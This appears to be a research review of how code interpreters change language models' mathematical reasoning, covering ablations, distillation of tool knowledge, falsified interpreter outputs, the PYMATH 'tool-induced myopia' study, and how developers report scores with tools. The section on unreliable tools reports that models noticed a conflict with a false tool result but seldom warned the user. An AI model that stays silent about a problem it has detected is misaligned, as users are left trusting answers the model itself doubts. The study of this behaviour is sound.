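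2. In another row, the known term's switch is off, the shared bits are 0111 and the output is 1. The known term equals 0, so the next term must equal 1. Its bits are among bits 2, 3 and 4.
3. Only bits 2 and 4 are in both lists, so they make up the next term.

The method stays the same as the list of known terms grows, but the calculation gets longer. With 255 known terms and 32 rows, the calculation involves 8,160 term values, though about half are zero because the switch is off. A single mistake in a row reverses what that row implies. A guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

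Two frontier models from 2026 got the following numbers of answers right.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Both models could do the task on a small scale but failed almost completely on a larger one unless they could run code. Access to code execution produced much larger gains here than it has for a frontier model in algebra or geometry. These gains still combine the effects of writing code and running it, so Koplow and colleagues ran a further test on two smaller models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Thinking.

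In one experiment, each model first used code to find a term when 31 terms were known. The researchers then kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output, told the model it could no longer run code, and gave it new rows for the next term. The model made a prediction and could revise it up to three times. Chance accuracy was 0.45%. In 500 trials, the smaller model was right 0.2% of the time at first and never after its revisions, while the larger one stayed at 0.4%.

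The models already had a correct method, written as a program, and only had to apply it to new data with one more known term. For these models, neither a good plan nor a chance to reconsider could make up for not running the code.

The test could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Without tools, both models were near chance with 31 known terms, so a written program would have had to help a lot to have a visible effect. Repeating the test with fewer known terms, where the larger model sometimes succeeded in text, would show whether the program helps at all. The revisions also gave the models no new information about whether their answers were right.

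Running code does provide such information. With 127 known terms, the larger model often needed only one call, while the smaller one had to run and repair its program several times. Longer deliberation doesn't explain these gains either, though it might explain those in the SageMath comparison. With 31 known terms, the models used at most about 35% more tokens with code than without, and the larger one often used fewer.

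An ablation in *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that executing code contributes to scores. Scores fell when the researchers switched off the interpreter for a model trained to use it, and when they trained a model on the same questions without code. The first result is hard to interpret because training with a tool can itself weaken text-only reasoning, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

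### Training on SymPy solutions rewritten as text

If code improves the organisation of a solution, a model might learn that organisation from examples and keep it without the tool. In *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on solutions that had originally used SymPy but no longer mentioned it.

They produced these solutions in four steps:

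1. GPT-4.1-mini solved problems with a set of SymPy functions for tasks such as factoring, solving equations and integrating. It planned first, then called one function at a time and reflected on each result. It answered about 46% of 25,000 problems correctly, and Huang and colleagues kept those 11,600 solutions.
2. For each SymPy call, the same model wrote out a solution by hand, without code.
3. It then compared the result with SymPy's output. If they didn't match, it tried again, up to three times.
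4. Finally, it merged the plan and the written steps into one continuous solution, with instructions not to mention SymPy or code.

One call, for example, uses SymPy to solve x² + y² = 16 together with (x − 2)² + y² = 16. SymPy returns (1, √15) and (1, −√15) with no explanation. The rewritten version subtracts one equation from the other to get x = 1, then substitutes this to get y² = 15.

Huang and colleagues used the rewritten solutions to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and tested it without tools.

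| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| AMC, an easier competition than AIME | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.1 |

The scores rose slightly on the harder sets and fell by more on the easier ones. The losses are better established than the gains. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a fall of 4.4 points means about 58 fewer correct answers, far more than chance would explain. The AIME scores appear to correspond to 7 and 9 correct answers out of 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

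Huang and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the model absorbed knowledge from the tool. But they didn't train a second model, as a control, on text solutions that GPT-4.1-mini wrote without SymPy. Any good set of worked solutions might have produced similar gains. They also didn't test the trained model with SymPy, so they couldn't compare the gain that remained without the tool with the full gain from using it.

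The nearest figures are for another model, GPT-4o-mini. On the hardest problems in six subjects of MATH, its average score rose from 45% in text to 54% with the SymPy functions, and its score in intermediate algebra rose from 20% to 36%. But the version with SymPy also had a planning stage and could reflect after each step, so its gain has the same confound as the comparisons discussed earlier.

One failure suggests that the model did learn a style of solution, though not always a useful one. A word problem gives a frog's weight as 50 pounds and relates the weights of four other animals to it. The original model worked out each weight in turn and got the correct total of 260 pounds. The trained model assigned a variable to each animal, wrote a system of equations and got 270. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake with SymPy, but this model over-formalised the problem without using a tool.

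GPT-4.1-mini could nearly always reproduce SymPy's result in words for factoring and definite integrals, but it failed more often on inequalities and systems of linear equations. When all its attempts failed, Huang and colleagues left the original SymPy call in place for the final rewriting step. Some training solutions may therefore state a result without showing how to reach it, which would make them poor training examples for a model that can't call SymPy.

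### When the interpreter returns wrong numbers

Another way to test how much a solution depends on execution is to let the code run but change its result. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* with 14 models and 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers.

Whenever a program ran successfully, the researchers multiplied every number it printed by a factor chosen for that problem. They drew an error size p between 1 and 100, set r = 1 + p/100, and either multiplied or divided the output by r. For half of the problems, they also reversed the sign. If the program printed 100 and p was 20, the model would read 120, 83.333, −120 or −83.333. The altered output looked like an ordinary result, with no error message.

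The models gave the altered number as their final answer in 35.5% of attempts. This could be reasonable on problems they couldn't solve on their own, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the problems that each model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. On these, the rate was 33.5%. It ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B and 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 49.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, although all four solved at least 93% of the problems unaided.

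Some of this trust is reasonable. Preferring Python's result is normally the better policy, because real Python almost never gets a multiplication wrong, whereas these models got about 15% of answers wrong on their own. Trust is harder to defend when the result is obviously implausible. On problems they could solve, the models still accepted 15.5% of results with the wrong sign. In a separate condition, where the errors were larger than a factor of two, they accepted 22.7%.

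The models accepted false results less often for addition (13%) than for logarithms (58%), where an error is harder to notice without redoing the calculation. They also accepted false results in word problems. On 871 problems from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large numbers, seven models gave the false value for 21.4% of the problems they had solved without the tool.

Many of the models detected that something was wrong. When Qwen3-235B-Think answered with a false value, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% of the time. The model warned the user in only 7% of these cases.

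Yang and colleagues then instructed six models to compare the tool's result with what they already knew and with the constraints of the task. The share of false results that the models accepted fell from 40.2% to 31.2%. An instruction to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered it to 30.4%. Neither instruction lowered accuracy when the interpreter worked properly. The effect varied a lot between models. The instruction to compare cut the rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 48.8% to 23.7% but had no effect on the rate for Gemma 4 31B.

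Extra calls help less than one might expect because the factor is fixed for each problem, so repeating a calculation gives the same wrong number. A model could detect the fault by printing a value it already knows, such as 1.

Interpreters rarely fail like this in practice, but incorrect programs often give the same result, a plausible number with no error message. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, 70% of the failures with executed code were programs that ran normally and returned a wrong answer. The two cases differ because a model can find a real mistake by rereading its program, whereas in Yang and colleagues' test the program was usually right. They tested their strongest models, including Opus 4.8, only with a faulty web search, so the rates for code may not apply to frontier models.

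### Calculation and planning

There is now strong evidence that executing code helps models with long calculations. Models often write correct programs whose results they can't work out themselves, and the smaller Qwen models couldn't work out the results even with a working program to follow. Altering the interpreter's output also changes many final answers, so models use that output even on problems they could solve without it. Execution should matter less for competition problems, which usually need much less calculation.

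The role of planning is less clear. Tong and colleagues ran each program once and took its output as the answer, so the models could not change their plans after seeing a result. Koplow and colleagues let their models revise their code, but the method for finding each term stayed the same.

Lin and Xu describe solutions in which planning and execution are harder to separate. In one, the model used a simple case to find a candidate value of √3 for an unknown constant, then used Python to test it numerically in many other cases. In other solutions, the model reduced the problem to a search before writing any code, or chose a method first and used Python only for tedious vector algebra. Removing the interpreter would affect all of these solutions, but only in the first would the model also lose information it needed to choose its next step.

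In Gou and colleagues' test, GPT-4 did better when it alternated text and code than when it wrote a single program. This fits the idea that seeing intermediate results improves planning, but the extra written reasoning could also explain it. A better test would let a model run unlimited code in both conditions but require a complete plan before it sees any output in one of them. Any difference in scores would then come from using intermediate results to plan.

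## What the written solutions show when code is available

Traces show how a model used Python to solve a problem, which scores do not. Two solutions can reach the same answer with the same number of Python calls, but one may have used Python to multiply two large numbers, while the other may have used it to try ten thousand cases and print the one that worked.

### Calculation, search and experiment

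Lin and Xu found three recurring patterns in the solutions of their tool-using model, which still outscored its text-only counterpart at 256 attempts.

The simplest use of code is for tedious calculations. In a triangle problem, the model worked out the corners' coordinates in text and used Python to compute the angle bisector and the reflection of a line.

In the second pattern, the model reasons until a program can search what is left. One problem concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. It asks how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, allow such a polygon. The model wrote x for a/(a + b) and reduced the question to whether this equation has a solution between 0 and 1, apart from x = 1/2:

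m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

Its program tested all 10,000 pairs for a change of sign and counted 940.

The search ran correctly, but the equation assumes that the centre of the circle is inside the polygon. A triangle with sides of about 1.97, 1 and 1 fits in a circle of radius 2.97 with the centre outside it. The pair (1, 2) should therefore count, although the equation has no solution for it. Ten pairs are missing for this reason, so the correct count is 950. Running the code couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the model made it before writing any code.

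The third pattern is experiment. The problem with the unknown constant √3, mentioned earlier, involves two cubics with positive coefficients p, q, r and s:

pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s and qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r.

The problem asks for the largest λ such that at least one of the polynomials always has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model set all four coefficients to 1 and got a ratio |b|/|a| of √3. It then used Python to find the roots of other cubics, which gave ratios such as 5.8 and 4.9. Because none of the ratios was below √3, it tried to prove algebraically that √3 was the answer.

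Lin and Xu describe this last step as a move towards a rigorous proof, but the proof is wrong. Its conclusion is that every non-real root has a ratio of at least √3. The cubic z³ + 3z² + 3.1z + 1.1 is a counterexample, because it has the required form and its roots −1 ± 0.316i have a ratio of 0.316. The model treated the term 4qa as positive, although a was negative in its first example. The answer √3 is right, but a valid proof has to use both cubics together.

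Models trained to use code seem to use it often for experiment and search. Cheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model and had Gemini 3 Flash label the main purpose of the code in each solution that reached the right answer. The trained model used code more often to explore small cases or search through possibilities than to do exact arithmetic.

Models without much of this training tend to use code late, to check their work. Li and colleagues compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with nearly the same average score. One learned from solutions that began with a hint to use Python, and used most of its code to verify results it had already reached in text (the paper reports 68.2% in one passage and 82.4% in another). The other learned from solutions with hints placed where a calculation got tedious, and split its code about evenly between verification and new calculation.

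Code run late to check an answer can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Cheng and colleagues give an example that uses Burnside's lemma, which counts arrangements when those that match after a rotation or reflection are treated as the same. The count is the average number of arrangements that a symmetry leaves unchanged. It must be a whole number, but the untrained model got 2,420/32 = 75.625 in text. It then wrote one program based on the same wrong assumptions. The program rounded down, and the model answered 75. The trained model, which ran code throughout, got the correct answer of 88.

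### Using code well

A model also has to choose how to use the interpreter. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, distinguish a calculator style, in which the model reasons in text and uses Python for single computations, from an algorithmic style, in which it writes a program to solve the whole problem. They argue that many failures come from choosing the wrong style.

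One of their examples asks for the first ten-digit prime in the decimals of π. A model that checked one block of digits at a time ran out of context, while a program that scanned the digits found 5926535897. Their other example, 1000!/(800! × 2!), is less convincing because the failure came from a Python mistake rather than a bad choice of style. Direct calculation crashed because Python's ordinary division operator returns a floating-point number, and the 591-digit result is too large for that format. The integer division operator would have avoided the crash.

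Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions in both styles, then on a teacher model's preferences between them. The preference stage raised the share of AIME24 problems that the model solved with code from 6.6% (two problems) to 26.7% (eight). The share of solutions that contained code rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, an increase the paper at one point calls a gain in accuracy. Because the results leave out problems solved without code, they don't show how much total accuracy improved.

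*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) looked for habits that strong models share. The study tested three models on symbolic reasoning tasks and used another model to label their solutions. Qwen3-8B, the best of the three, checked its results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44%, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama 3.1-8B.

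To test whether these habits cause success or just accompany it, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trained models on solutions rewritten to display the habits and compared the results with the same training on the original solutions. After reinforcement learning, the average score on three mathematics sets was higher with the rewritten solutions for Qwen2.5-7B (49.5 versus 44.7) and its coding version (52.8 versus 51.6), but lower for Qwen3-8B (65.6 versus 74.0). The rewriting evidently changed more than the four habits, so these results don't show that the habits alone caused the gains or the loss.

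### The PYMATH study

The largest study of how a code interpreter changes written solutions, *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026), concludes that it makes them worse. The paper calls this effect "tool-induced myopia", meaning that a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, even though it calls the tool correctly and the code runs without errors. Typical signs are listing cases instead of proving a claim, skipping a derivation, or stopping as soon as the code returns something plausible. Using Python for an exact calculation within a complete derivation doesn't count as myopia.

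The PYMATH benchmark contains problems where Python helps but isn't enough. GPT-5 selected 1,679 problems from 3,472 in four competition sets, and 1,448 of those selected come from Omni-MATH. Two of the researchers checked a sample and both confirmed 76.2% of the selected problems in it, so perhaps a quarter of the benchmark doesn't fit the description. They used 1,000 problems for testing and the rest for training.

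Seven models from 2024 and 2025 solved the problems with and without their built-in interpreters. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used four measures, and applied the last three only to solutions with correct final answers:

- Final-answer accuracy.
- Miss rate: the share of steps in a reference solution that are absent from the model's solution, as judged by GPT-5.
- Win rate: how often GPT-5 preferred the solution with tools to the one without. It saw them in random order and scored each for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic.
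- Step score: the verdict of a process reward model, which is a model trained to judge each step of a solution.

In the table, the figure without tools comes first and the figure with tools second. The win rate is for the solution with tools.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 / 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 / 85.9 |
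| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 / 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 / 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 / 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 / 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 / 43.3 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 / 71.1 |

Accuracy rose on average, but the other three measures got worse. Most of the accuracy gain came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, while the other five models gained an average of only 1.3 points.

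GPT-5 also labelled the types of error in each solution. With tools, arithmetic and algebra errors became rarer, but errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors. The gap between solutions with and without tools generally grew with the number of tool calls.

### When a search is a proof

Checking individual cases does not prove a general claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². A program that tested only the first forty values would print forty primes, and a model might reasonably conclude from that output that the formula always works.

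*BrokenMath* (2025), a theorem-proving benchmark, calls this mistake "overgeneralization" in its grading instructions. The term refers to a proof that covers one or more specific cases and then claims the general result.

Some searches are proofs, though. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a system that turns doubts about an answer into exact computations. One of its examples is an AIME problem that reduces to finding the smallest positive integer m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289. The system's first answer was 155, which satisfies the condition but isn't the smallest. A search gave 110. Checking the 109 smaller positive integers is enough to prove that answer correct.

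The traces that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues print fall between these examples. One problem is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Python to check all 15 ways of pairing the numbers, for every starting number up to some limit. The search found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and gave them as the answer.

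The model's solution needed one more line to be a proof, showing why the program could stop searching where it did. If the smallest number is n, the largest possible product of a pair is (n + 4)(n + 5), and the smallest possible sum of the other two products is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The sum can't exceed the product, so n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, which means n is at most 6. The program had already checked every case it needed to.

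In another trace, o4-mini was asked to find how many cells of a 7 × 7 board can be visited without repetition by a "lame king", which moves like a king but can't stay in the same column. The model gave the correct answer, 43, but justified the upper limit by citing a "sharper" counting argument that it never wrote out. The limit follows from a fact the model had already stated, that every move goes to a neighbouring column. The path therefore alternates between odd and even columns. Since the even columns have 21 cells, the path can include at most 22 cells in the odd ones, for a total of 43.

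In both cases, the missing argument was short and the model had most of what it needed. This supports the idea that the interpreter leads models to stop early. But a few examples can't show how often this happens or whether the same models would have written the argument without Python.

### How strong is the evidence?

The win rates are the most direct comparison, and they are mixed. GPT-5 preferred the solutions with tools for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. If each comparison covered roughly the problems that the model solved, chance could move an even split by about 4 to 6 points either way. By that standard, the judge clearly preferred solutions without tools for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, and clearly preferred those with tools for Claude Opus 4. The results for the other four are close to a tie, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the borderline. (The paper's headline figure,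 that models without tools won up to 41.5% more often, is the ratio of 58.6 to 41.4 for GPT-4.1-mini.)

Claude Opus 4 is a difficult case for the theory. It ran code on 99.8% of the problems, the highest rate of any model, so its solutions should have worsened the most. Its step score fell by 20 points, the largest drop in the table. But two measures of the same solutions give opposite results, so at least one of them is unreliable.

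The step score is the more doubtful of the two. Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini scores 93.0 and GPT-5 scores 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that process reward models struggle with the long, self-correcting solutions of reasoning models. If an interpreter makes solutions longer or breaks them up with code, the score could fall for the same reason.

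The rise in the miss rate is harder to dismiss because it occurred in all seven models, but it is small. For a reference solution with ten steps, the number of missing steps would go from 4.6 to 4.9. Even without tools, solutions with correct answers lacked nearly half the reference steps. Many of them had presumably taken another route. A solution that finds the circumradius of a triangle from coordinates will miss most of the steps in one that uses the formula abc/4K, though both are valid. Code lends itself to coordinates and searches, so the miss rate would rise even if every argument were complete.

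A derivation may also be in the program's comments, which a grader may not read. In a solution printed in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), the model counts the values of a + b + ab up to 100 with a loop that stops early. The model justifies this in a comment, noting that the expression increases with b when a is fixed. A grader who read only the prose would conclude that the model had given no reason for stopping early.

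The two versions' averages may cover different problems. With tools, o4-mini answered 644 of the 1,000 test problems correctly, and without them it answered 451. If each average covers every problem that version solved, the average with tools includes many more hard problems, whose longer reference solutions have more steps to miss. The averages should cover only problems that both versions solved.

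Difficulty could explain the pattern with tool calls too. A model probably makes more calls when a problem is hard, and its arguments on hard problems are worse with or without code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the complexity of the programs didn't predict the miss rate, but that doesn't rule out difficulty, because a model can write twenty short programs for a hard problem. They also don't separate solutions that ran no code from those with up to three calls. That comparison would be useful because, in Cheng and colleagues' test, offering Python to a model lowered its accuracy although it made almost no calls.

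The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the models under test. It selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and labelled the errors. Language models can be poor at spotting a wrong step in a solution with a correct answer. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, includes a test with 60 misstated rules planted in such solutions, and none of four judges flagged more than about a third of them. A judge like this may penalise a solution that openly relies on a script, and so shows where its argument is missing, more than one that hides the gap in fluent prose.

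Researchers can measure this weakness before they rely on a judge. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) generates worked solutions to equations, inserts an invalid step, and then restores the correct final answer. A judge that passes these solutions is checking the answer rather than the reasoning. A version that replaced proofs with searches would show whether GPT-5 can recognise that substitution, which is the fault PYMATH is about.

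Human graders are slower, but they can give credit for steps and deduct marks for gaps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), they gave up to seven points for covering the expected steps and three for the answer, and deducted points when a solution missed cases or didn't argue that a value was optimal. Of 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 had low process scores. The rubric starts from a list of expected steps, so an unusual solution could still lose marks.

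Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves. They took those with a correct answer where GPT-5 had preferred the version without tools and the process reward model had found errors, then chose the ten with the highest miss rates for each model. Two of the researchers found tool-induced myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). This confirms that the fault exists and isn't rare among the solutions judged most likely to have it, though nearly half of those did not. The sample can't show how common the fault is overall, because the researchers used these same measures to select it. They also didn't read a matching sample of solutions written without tools, some of which would also have skipped steps.

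The study makes a good case that models with an interpreter sometimes replace an argument with a search. The evidence that tools generally make reasoning worse is weak, and all of it comes from models more than a year old.

### Two attempts at a remedy

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two ways to change this behaviour in GPT-4.1. The simpler one added a sentence after each problem telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning.

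The other was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. The researchers made the rejected ones by having GPT-4.1 rewrite parts of the same solutions to rely on the code's output and skip steps. Both solutions in a pair had the same correct answer, so the model couldn't learn the preference from the answers.

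| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate against plain tool version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| With tools | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| With tools and added sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| With tools and preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

The added sentence removed most of the accuracy gain from the tools, and the resulting win rate was barely distinguishable from a tie. Preference training kept the accuracy, lowered the miss rate below the level without tools, and produced solutions that GPT-5 preferred fairly clearly. Its 0.6-point gain in accuracy is only six problems and could easily be chance.

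The step score fell under both remedies. Either the remedies made the individual steps worse, or the score is not a valid measure of reasoning and shouldn't count as evidence of myopia.

The training may also have changed GPT-4.1's wording more than its reasoning. The instructions for the rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model could have learned to avoid them, and a judge might then find its solutions more convincing. The lower miss rate is some evidence against this, since new wording alone shouldn't supply missing steps. A blind comparison by human readers could help settle the question.

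### When the problem asks only for an answer

A more basic reply to the complaint about myopia is that AIME and most of the problems in these benchmarks ask for a number, and a student who finds it by trying cases gets full marks. On this view, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues are marking models down for stopping at the answer, which is all that was required. It would be fairer to ask models for a complete proof both with and without tools, and check whether those with tools still leave gaps.

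Mathematicians also routinely calculate small cases to find a pattern, and look for counterexamples before they spend time on a proof. In a third PYMATH trace, Claude Opus 4 used code to explore a problem about sets of points and found that its construction reached 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n for n = 2, 3 and 4. This is a sensible way to find a conjecture, but three cases are weak evidence that the formula holds for every n. The expression n² + n + 41 is prime for forty consecutive values, n = 0 to 39, but not for n = 40.

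The reply is right about scores on answer-only tests, but solutions have other uses. A student who wants to learn a method gets little from a program that prints 43. Someone who needs to rely on the answer has to know either that the search covered every case or why the remaining cases can't matter. For the six consecutive integers, one inequality rules out the remaining cases. If the model can't find such an argument, its solution can still list the cases checked and label the result a conjecture.

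## How developers and leaderboards report results with tools

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 when it could run Python, and that the larger o3 scored 98.4%. When OpenAI took the most common answer from eight attempts, both models got every problem right. OpenAI acknowledged that access to a computer makes AIME meaningfully easier, and warned that the scores "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access". It repeated the warning in August in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

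The warning is about comparing different models. Measuring the gain from tools requires scores for the same model with and without them, and developers only sometimes publish both.

### AIME 2025 with and without Python

The scores without tools for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published four months after the scores with Python. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores with and without tools for two open models at three levels of reasoning effort, with longer reasoning at higher levels. The rows for Claude, Grok and Kimi, and GPT-5's score with Python, come from a comparison that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published on its Kimi site in November 2025. Moonshot compared its K2 Thinking model with several rivals, mostly using scores from the rivals' own announcements. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro come from VentureBeat's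 *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math*.

The last column gives the gain as a share of the errors that the model made without tools.

| Model | Released | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Aug 2025 | 37.1 | 57.5 | 20.4 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | Aug 2025 | 50.4 | 72.9 | 22.5 | 45% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | Sep 2025 | 51.0 | 75.2 | 24.2 | 49% |
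| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | Aug 2025 | 72.1 | 90.4 | 18.3 | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | Aug 2025 | 80.0 | 91.6 | 11.6 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 13.0 | 100% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 88.9 | 98.4 | 9.5 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | Aug 2025 | 91.7 | 98.7 | 7.0 | 84% |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 7.1 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Aug 2025 | 92.5 | 97.9 | 5.4 | 72% |
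| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 6.8 | 93% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 4.6 | 84% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 94.6 | 99.6 | 5.0 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 95 | 100 | 5 | 100% |

As the score without tools rises from about 50% to 95%, the gain from adding Python falls from more than 20 points to about 5. Most of this is a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points. The share of errors removed rises, from between a third and a half for the three weakest entries to at least 72% for every entry that scored above 85% without tools. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that strong models had stopped benefiting from Python.

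A single problem can account for much of a gain this small. Problem 15 of one of the 2025 papers asks how many ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), each at most 3⁶, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, from mid-2025, notes that no model had yet solved it in independent tests, although it is easy with a Python script. (Epoch AI is a research group that runs its own tests of models.)

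Trying every triple (a, b, c) would take about 387 million checks. A faster program first counts how often each remainder occurs when the 729 cubes are divided by 3⁷ = 2,187. For each of the 531,441 pairs (a, b), it then looks up how many values of c make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 2,187. The total is 885,735 triples. Without a computer, the solver has to work out which cubes can cancel each other modulo powers of 3.

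With Python, o4-mini must have solved this problem, because a model that always misses one problem in 30 can't score above 96.7%. If it always missed the problem without Python, that problem alone accounts for 3.3 points of its 6.8-point gain.

The pattern is less regular on AIME 2024. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b went from 95.8% to 96.6% with tools, a gain of about a quarter of a problem. *AgentMath* (2025) lists o4-mini at 93.4% without tools and 98.7% with them. Without tools, each model missed only one or two problems on average, so the gain depended on whether a program helped with those.

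Longer reasoning can raise scores more than tools do. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium added 29.6 points on AIME 2025 without tools, while giving it tools at low effort added 22.5. The tools helped much less outside mathematics, adding only 1 point at low effort on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

By 2026, AIME scores were too high for tools to raise them much. In April, Moonshot reported scores between 95.8% and 99.2% for five models on AIME 2026, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page. The row doesn't indicate whether the models had tools. If they didn't, Python could have added at most 4.2 points to the lowest score and 0.8 to the highest.

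### Pairs on harder tests

Tools produce larger gains on tests where scores without them are further below 100%. In Moonshot's November 2025 comparison, Python raised Kimi K2 0905's score from 38.8% to 70.4% on HMMT25, the competition set that Cheng and colleagues also used. It raised K2 Thinking's score from 89.4% to 95.1% and GPT-5's from 93.3% to 96.7%.

Moonshot's April 2026 results include scores with and without a Python interpreter on MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures. MathVision covers subjects besides geometry, but these scores are among the closest published evidence on whether a general Python interpreter helps recent models with geometry.

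| Model | Without Python | With Python | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.2 | 84.6 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.4 | 93.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.8 | 95.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 4.1 |

With Python, four of the models made about half as many errors, but Kimi K2.5 made almost as many as without it. Kimi K2.6 scored 3.2 points higher than K2.5 without Python and 8.2 points higher with it. K2.6 therefore seems better at using Python as well as at solving the problems, unless Moonshot also improved the test setup.

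Some of the MathVision gain may come from reading the figures more accurately, because a model can use Python to crop or enlarge a figure as well as to calculate. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual perception with little to calculate, Python raised K2.6's score from 39.8% to 68.5%. The rivals' MathVision scores are marked with an asterisk, which Moonshot used in its earlier comparison for tests it had run itself. A developer has less reason to find the best settings for a competitor's model than for its own.

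### When one of the two scores is missing

OpenAI's table for GPT-5 reports AIME 2025 (94.6%) and HMMT 2025 (93.3%) only without tools, and FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, only with Python (26.3%). Each row is clearly labeled, but readers can't calculate from the table how much tools changed the score on any of the three.

A chart in the gpt-oss model card mixes AIME scores obtained with and without tools. It compares the gpt-oss models with other OpenAI models, including o3-mini, which had no tools, according to a footnote. A reader who misses the footnote will credit the newer models themselves with some of the benefit of tools. The full table later in the card lets a careful reader correct for this.

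That table labels its AIME rows only "with tools", which doesn't rule out web search. OpenAI had trained the models to use a browser as well as Python, and the AIME 2025 answers were online by then. OpenAI had, however, specified Python for o3 and o4-mini.

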